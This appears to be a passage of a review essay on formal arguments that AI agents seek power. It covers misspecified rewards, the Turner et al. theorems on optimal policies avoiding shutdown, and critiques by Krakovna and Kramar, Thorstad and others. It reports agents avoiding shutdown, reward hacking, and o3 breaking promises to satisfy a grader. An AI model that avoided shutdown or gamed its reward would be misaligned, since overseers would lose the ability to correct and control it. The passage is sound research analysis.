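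Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. A designer who knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal might assign the intermediate state a reward of 5. An agent that goes on to the goal gets (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5 per step. The optimal policy for the designer's objective is therefore to stay, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

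Van Roy connects this to an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on people's choices between clips of play got stuck at the top of the ladder, probably because people preferred clips in which it was getting closer to the key. This kind of failure requires an optimal policy but very few actions, though in this example the result was a useless agent rather than a catastrophe.

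Marklund and colleagues try to show when the result would be a catastrophe. They consider an agent that knows its environment exactly and maximizes a fixed objective based only on outcomes. An untrained humanoid robot would probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent one maximizing a random objective might rearrange the whole world. They therefore ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain for its optimal policy to be safe, and prove a lower bound:

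bits of information ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, where the outcome is the one with the highest average. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities v and q, respectively. Here v is the lowest acceptable performance, and q is half a standard deviation above the average performance of an agent that maximizes the best objective chosen without knowledge of people's preferences.

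If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is manageable, but Marklund and colleagues expect objectives to need far more in practice. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

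The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about the others. An extension covers groups of outcomes with identical values, but still allows no learning from one group to another. People's preferences have much more structure. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will probably object to a flood in another. A learner that can use such patterns might need far less information, so the theorem is weak evidence about systems that generalize well.

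They also prove that partial optimization can help. They add a penalty for departing from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, similar to the KL penalty used with language models. If some such policies turn out better than others, even a tiny amount of information is enough for some objective and some penalty to produce a better policy than the starting one. But the theorem doesn't specify which penalty to use, and a penalty strong enough to prevent harm may also prevent much of the benefit.

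### Optimal policies and open options

The power-seeking argument is meant to apply to nearly every objective. Its best-known mathematical form predates Alex Turner's essay on reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open. The following environment is small enough to check by hand.

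```
          ┌──> off  (stays off)
start ────┤
          └──> corridor ──┬──> kitchen  (can stay)
                          └──> garage   (can stay)
```

Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the final state it reaches matters. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways.

| Off | Kitchen | Garage | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
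| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Corridor |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Corridor |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Corridor |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Corridor |

Shutting down is optimal in two of the six cases. With n rooms and no two rewards equal, it is optimal in 1/(n + 1) of the cases.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They take any reward function, list all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, and compare how many favour each action. Their theorem requires the long-run outcomes available through one action to contain a copy of those available through the other, after swapping the names of some states. Here, swapping "off" with "kitchen" gives such a copy. Every reward function that favours shutting down therefore has a partner that favours the corridor, so at least as many favour the corridor as favour shutting down. The argument doesn't work in reverse,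 because shutting down leads to only one state, which cannot contain a copy of the two available through the corridor.

They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get reward from it:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of acting optimally from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the average runs over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of "off" is 1/2 and the power of the corridor is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such rewards.

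The shutdown result also relies on an unlimited horizon. Suppose "off" gives a reward of 6 per step, the kitchen 10, and the corridor 0. The agent has to pass through the corridor to reach the kitchen, so the kitchen is better only if the discount factor γ is above 0.6. Turner and colleagues prove theorems that hold for every discount factor, but these require the copied options to match step by step, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy.

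These proofs concern an agent's own options and don't model people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads it to the first set, rearranging that setting leads it to the second. If n different rearrangements always work and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the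 second set as to the first.

The table of six reward functions is a case with n = 2, since the reward for "off" can be swapped with the reward for either room. A procedure that tries actions partly at random and then picks the best one it has found is also retargetable, but a procedure that shuts down regardless of its reward function is not.

This removes the need for a global optimum, but the algorithm must still explore well. In Montezuma's Revenge, the DQN algorithm doesn't explore well enough to learn to leave the first room, so no reward placed elsewhere can get it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be far more retargetable. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable in general, and that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most reward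 functions.

In a footnote, they also repeat Turner's caution that a trained policy does not necessarily pursue the reward used to train it. Their result can still hold if changing the reward reliably changes what the agent pursues. They think changing the reward would have this effect, but call this speculation too.

### From most reward functions to trained agents

None of these theorems gives the probability that a trained agent will resist shutdown. They count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues make this point themselves, but add that finding a reward function without bad incentives may be hard.

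Suppose a developer wants the agent in the diagram to shut down and gives "off" the highest reward. Suppose also that training produces an agent with that goal 90% of the time, and an agent with a goal drawn at random from the six the other 10%. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then 0.1 × 4/6, or about 7%. With 1,000 rooms instead of two, it rises only to about 10%. The probability depends mainly on how often training misses the intended goal, which the theorems don't address.

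Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to narrow this gap by counting only goals in the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions for which the agent's choices in training were optimal. Suppose a robot trained in a warehouse moves to a new building with an off switch and nine rooms where it could stay. It saw none of this in training. Rearranging the rewards inside the new building doesn't change which actions were best in the warehouse, so all the rearranged goals remain compatible. Under their assumptions, the robot avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, where n is the number of suitable places to stay. With nine rooms, that is at least 90% of them.

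More training steps or more data from the warehouse would not lower this figure, because the tied goals differ only in situations outside the training distribution. Training with off switches might lower it. The proof assumes that the robot can't get back from the new building to any state it visited in training, so it doesn't cover many milder changes of environment.

Krakovna and Kramar also explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, looks far enough ahead, and never faces a negative reward. The last condition matters because shutdown in their model yields its reward only once, while a room yields its reward repeatedly. If every state carried a penalty, shutting down and taking the penalty once could be the best choice under every rearrangement.

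The argument depends most on the assumption that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Turner's later criticism of counting arguments for deceptive alignment applies here too. If training favours a simple rule such as "stop when told to", the robot may follow it in the new building, even though most compatible goals would have it do otherwise. If training instead favours "keep moving parcels", the robot may avoid the switch in nearly every building. Inductive bias could therefore make the true probability much lower or higher than 90%.

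Another argument is that training would select goals that lead to power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce the goals of a deceptively aligned policy because the policy gets high reward. This argument doesn't require a random draw, but it assumes that the policy already has such goals.

### A harmless alternative to shutdown

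In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the counting itself. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the rest of the building has two rooms, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland in eight out of ten cases. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions would then send the agent there permanently.

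If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it's wrong because a sophisticated agent would see all sheep-counting as roughly the same, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer supported.

This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't remove the original worry. An agent that wants to deliver parcels has a reason to avoid Dreamland and being turned off, because it can't deliver parcels in either state. That reason comes from what the agent wants, not from how many states there are. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow reached a similar conclusion, that nobody can show agents will seek power in a problematic sense without more substantial assumptions about their desires. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options,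 for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful for a goal and an agent pursuing power by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack comparable restraints. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model one way this could happen, in which a system's objective omits well-being and so gives it no reason of its own to protect well-being. Their model does not establish whether training would produce goals with such gaps.

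Thorstad expects capable systems to learn better values than that. As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. His example shows that GPT-4o can recognize the right answer to a hypothetical question, but it is weak evidence of how a model would act. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, for example, the late checkpoint of o3 usually broke its promise if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing the task.

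*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, but finds that the idea often predicts little, because in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. The paper argues that the idea is more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. During training, developers could safely offer such a chance only as a honeypot.
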